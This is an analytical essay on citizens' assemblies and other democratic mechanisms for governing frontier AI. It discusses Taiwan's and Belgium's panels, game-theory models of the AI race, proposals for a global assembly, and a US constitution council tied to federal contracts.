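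The members met in 44 or 45 online rooms (Tang has given both figures) of about ten people each. An AI system showed transcripts, summarised the discussion, reminded quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. According to Tang, the only rule was that each room had to find something everyone in it could live with, and only those ideas went forward. Taide, a Taiwanese language model, then combined the rooms' proposals into one package. Eighty-five per cent of the members agreed with it and the rest said they could live with it.

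In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law with support from several parties. The law required large advertising platforms to check who was paying for advertisements and to take down fraudulent ones. Tang reports that impersonation advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year.

That figure comes from the minister who ran the assembly, and it does not separate the assembly's effect from the effects of police work or the platforms' own changes. The government was under pressure to act on fraud anyway and might have passed a similar law. Still, the assembly gave legislators a rule that people who were worried about censorship had examined and accepted, which a poll could not have done. Tang says the ministry also held an assembly on the public sector's use of AI, and now consults the people affected by each category of AI risk.

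The law reached the platforms that carried the advertisements, which needed Taiwanese customers. It left the developers of the image and voice generators alone.

The consent rule would also cause trouble if an assembly were considering the pace of research. Tang acknowledges that the rule stops the most drastic proposals in the room where they arise. If a fifth of the public could not live with a pause in frontier training, the chance that a random room of ten contained none of them would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Unless the discussion changed minds, a pause that 80 per cent of people could accept would get through in only about five rooms out of 44.

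### Belgium's panel

Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April to write a citizens' view of AI in Europe. They welcomed useful applications, such as those in health care, but wanted people to stay in control.

The panel had little left to decide, because negotiators had settled the substance of the AI Act in December 2023 and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, while the panel was still meeting. Its advice was meant to inform the EU's broad priorities for the next five years. The agenda that European leaders adopted in June 2024 lists AI among the technologies in which Europe should build its own capacity, but they would surely have wanted that without the panel. No specific rule or budget appears to have resulted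 from the panel's advice.

Members of Belgium's assembly had more time together than members of Taiwan's, and they met in person. The difference in effect probably has more to do with what each assembly was asked. Belgium asked for a vision, whereas Taiwan asked about one kind of harm while legislators still had a law to write.

### Two races and a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang would ask a global assembly a narrower question than Belgium's and a much harder one than Taiwan's. They see a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The main argument that the companies and American officials make against binding rules is that China would win the larger race.

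Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. They all prefer the stag and would leave only for fear that the others will leave first. In AI, the stag is a frontier that moves slowly enough for people to make it safe, and the hare is the temporary lead a company or country can gain by racing on.

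If the comparison is right, restraint is possible without a world government. Landemore and Tang argue that the players need assurance, which requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification, but the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust their findings.

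Landemore and Tang therefore want the assembly to be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its members would be chosen by lot, so they would have no product to sell or election to win, but they would still depend on technical inspectors for the facts. Independent experts could also serve as witnesses. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted such experts more than either the federal government or industry to set limits on AI.

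Tang wants to slow only some kinds of AI. In a Japanese television interview two days before the joint essay, summarized in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, Tang (2026) compared AI tools to means of transport that range from bicycles to rockets. In Tang's view, translation should keep accelerating, and the computing power intended for systems that nobody understands should go to uses known to be safe. This would be easier if translation tools and the systems that cause concern were separate products, but at present the same general-purpose model may translate a leaflet and break into a network.

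### When restraint is worth the risk

An example with purely illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the number of players. Suppose restraint is worth 10 to a developer if all the others hold back, and nothing if even one of them races. Racing is worth 4 whatever the others do. Each of the others holds back with probability *p*, independently of the rest. With *n* other developers, the expected value of restraint is:

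value of restraint = 10 × *pⁿ*

| Other developers | Value of restraint if *p* = 0.9 | Value of restraint if *p* = 0.98 | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 4 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 4 |

Restraint is worth about twice as much as racing when there are two others, but racing is the better choice when there are ten, even though each of the ten is 90 per cent likely to cooperate.

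Verification could change this in two ways. Developers are more likely to hold back if they expect inspectors to catch violations, and raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.98 makes restraint with ten other developers worthwhile again. Early detection also makes misplaced trust less harmful, because a developer that quickly learns of a rival's training run can resume its own. If failed restraint were worth 3 instead of nothing, restraint with ten others would be worth about 5.4 even with *p* at 0.9.

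The assumption that developers decide independently is probably wrong, which strengthens the case for restraint. A law that bound every American company would make their decisions correlated, so a game with eleven players would come closer to one with two or three. Because the United States and China have most of the computing power, their two governments could regulate most frontier training.

The model is also too strict in assuming that the whole effort fails if any one participant deserts. A university with a small cluster of chips could leave without causing that, but the departure of an open-weight model developer three months behind the leaders soon might.

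### If it is a prisoner's dilemma instead

These calculations assume that no developer would rather race while the others hold back. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 12, because the winner gets a market or a military advantage to itself. Racing is then worth more than restraint whether the others hold back (12 against 10) or race (4 against 0), which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer with proof that its rivals were complying would still not join them, and might be tempted to exploit their restraint.

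Penalties could make the agreement hold. A fine worth 3 would cut the reward for racing alone from 12 to 9, less than the 10 for shared restraint, and the game would be a stag hunt again. But an assembly could not collect the fine by itself.

The companies' behaviour in 2026 fits the stag hunt fairly well. Anthropic unilaterally accepted a short wait between models and asked for a longer one that would also bind its rivals. It is less clear whether the governments' behaviour fits. President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he would rather race even if China stopped. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy for the consultancy behind the Trivium China Podcast, argues in the episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

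Both governments rejected Amodei's call, but that does not show which game they are playing, because players in a stag hunt also refuse to cooperate when they distrust each other. A better test would be to offer each government reliable inspection of the other's data centres and see whether it still refused. Schaefer's prediction is discouraging. Based on Beijing's conduct over COVID-19, she expects it to respond to a major AI incident by closing itself off rather than sharing what happened.

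### Who would convene it and pay

A global assembly can be organised. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, point to a 2021 pilot on climate change. Its organisers picked points on a world map at random, weighted by population, and local groups recruited people nearby. A final draw selected 100 members, who met online for 68 hours. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe work on a more lasting institution, also meant to begin with climate. The global assembly on genome editing had organisers and money but apparently never met.

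Landemore had published a plan for AI a month before the joint essay. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, would prefer a long process held in person but fears there is no time, so she proposes three stages:

1. AI chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This produces a draft "constitution" within months, with regional differences shown.
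2. People discuss the draft with each other online, in real time, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

She turns to the companies for the first stage because only they can reach so many people at once, and she asks Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to commit money and their platforms. The UN would convene the final assembly and guarantee that the companies did not control the process.

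This is hard to reconcile with independence from companies and governments, because a developer would supply the platform, part of the money and the model that summarised the answers. Weinberg warns that automated summaries tend to understate disagreement and omit uncommon views, and that participants cannot easily check them. Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She also cites *The Economist*'s finding that AI models often reflect values more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed.

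The UN does not solve the problem, because it answers to governments, and the United States rejects its role in AI. A fund with many donors, none of whom could choose the question or the experts, would come closer to the proposal in the September essay.

Most people in the world would never be invited, whoever sent the invitations. Tang's earlier sketch of a global process included local meetings for everyone not chosen by lottery, along with some direct democracy. These would bring more people into the discussion, but they would also raise the cost and reintroduce self-selection.

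### Members who cannot speak freely

An assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 17 people from China and four from the United States. A Chinese member might get into trouble at home for wanting to slow down Chinese companies, and if she defended them, the other members would wonder whether she meant it. The difficulty goes well beyond China, because 72 per cent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2022, according to a report that DemocracyNext cites.

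Secret ballots would hide how members voted but not what they said in discussion. Anonymous members could speak more freely, but outsiders could not then check that the lottery had been fair, and a government could more easily plant its own people. Recruiting Chinese people who live abroad would avoid both problems, but the sample would be less representative.

Landemore's first stage has the same weakness. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not officially available in mainland China, so organisers would need Chinese chatbots, which must follow the state's censorship rules. She appeals to technology leaders in China for help, but the assembly is supposed to reassure Washington and Beijing about each other, and Washington would be quick to doubt any Chinese contribution that Beijing could have filtered.

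### Why anyone would comply

No developer would have to obey the assembly. Landemore compares her proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She expects that countries that refuse would lose diplomatic credibility and miss out on joint safety research and favourable arrangements for chips.

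These penalties would hurt a country that needs chips from others, but the threat is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries whose restraint matters most. The United States would hardly be affected because its companies design most of the chips, and it already withholds the best ones from China regardless of what China does about safety.

Decades are also too long, because advice about particular models goes out of date within a year. To avoid this problem, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance, within which officials would act quickly, and later judge whether the officials had acted legitimately. The assembly would leave technical diagnosis and emergencies to others.

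On pacing, members might decide how much evidence of safety a company should need before using a new model to build the next one. How much to require is a question about acceptable risk, which lay people can answer as well as anyone. Inspectors would then apply the standard to each model, and it would go out of date more slowly than a limit on computing power. A government would still have to turn the standard into law.

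### The case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that calls for more participation are mostly mistaken. He thinks nobody has shown why AI in particular needs this kind of democratic approval, since private organisations make many important decisions without it. Legislatures, regulators and courts already govern technology on the public's behalf, so new forums would often duplicate them. Participation also takes time and money, which favours people who have both, and a majority can overlook serious moral problems. He also thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it, such as biased software. He would rather make the existing administration more democratic.

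Himmelreich wrote before the release of ChatGPT and was addressing proposals to involve more people in more decisions, from design to deployment. His first point is weaker when applied to frontier AI, because people can't opt out of a catastrophe the way a customer can avoid a badly designed product.

Selection by lot resolves much of the complaint about resources, because a hundred paid members who each give 70 hours spend 7,000 hours in total, less than four people working full-time for a year. Evidence and discussion may also make moral oversights less likely, though they cannot rule them out.

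Himmelreich's objection about duplication is harder to dismiss. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists reasons why AI strains existing institutions, including its pace, market pressure and companies' ability to choose between jurisdictions. But an assembly is no better able than a parliament to deal with a company that moves abroad. Within one country, it might be simpler to give the regulator more staff and a legal duty to explain its decisions, as Himmelreich's argument suggests. A global assembly would duplicate less, since no parliament represents the people of every country that AI affects.

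The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that research on AI and democracy concentrates on random selection and deliberation, with Landemore's work as a leading example, and neglects the lasting groups through which people act together. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, by one of the same authors, argues more crudely that many people in AI would like democracy without the politics. The residents who stopped data centres in Ohio had petitions, lawyers and a candidate to vote against. An assembly, by contrast, disbands when its work ends, and a government that ignores its members loses no votes unless some other group takes up their cause.

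### A council whose choices affect contracts

Kevin Frazier's proposal for a People's AI Constitution Council is less ambitious but has a stronger enforcement mechanism. The council's 100 members, Americans chosen by lot, would serve two-year terms after three months of training. They would select three model constitutions, and a developer would have to train a model on one of them to sell it to the federal government.

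The council's members would choose between constitutions written by other people, as voters do in a referendum. AI companies, universities and non-profit groups could submit texts, as could any member of the public with 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, would analyse the texts and help prepare the training. Unlike most assemblies, the council would make the final choice itself, which puts it higher on Arnstein's ladder than the panels in Taiwan and Belgium.

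Companies could refuse and give up the contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks private customers would come to prefer models that met the federal standard. That is plausible for large firms that want a safe choice, but other customers may prefer models with fewer restrictions, which his proposal would still allow developers to sell.

The council would decide how models behave, not how fast companies build them. A constitution could require a model to refuse to help design its successor, but a company could apply that constitution only to the model it sold to the government and train a different one for its own researchers. Congress could apply the condition to the company instead, for example by requiring the government to buy only from developers that observe a waiting period between models, and let the council choose the length of that period. Federal purchasing would then put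 some pressure on American companies to slow their research, but none on Moonshot, which sells nothing to the US government.
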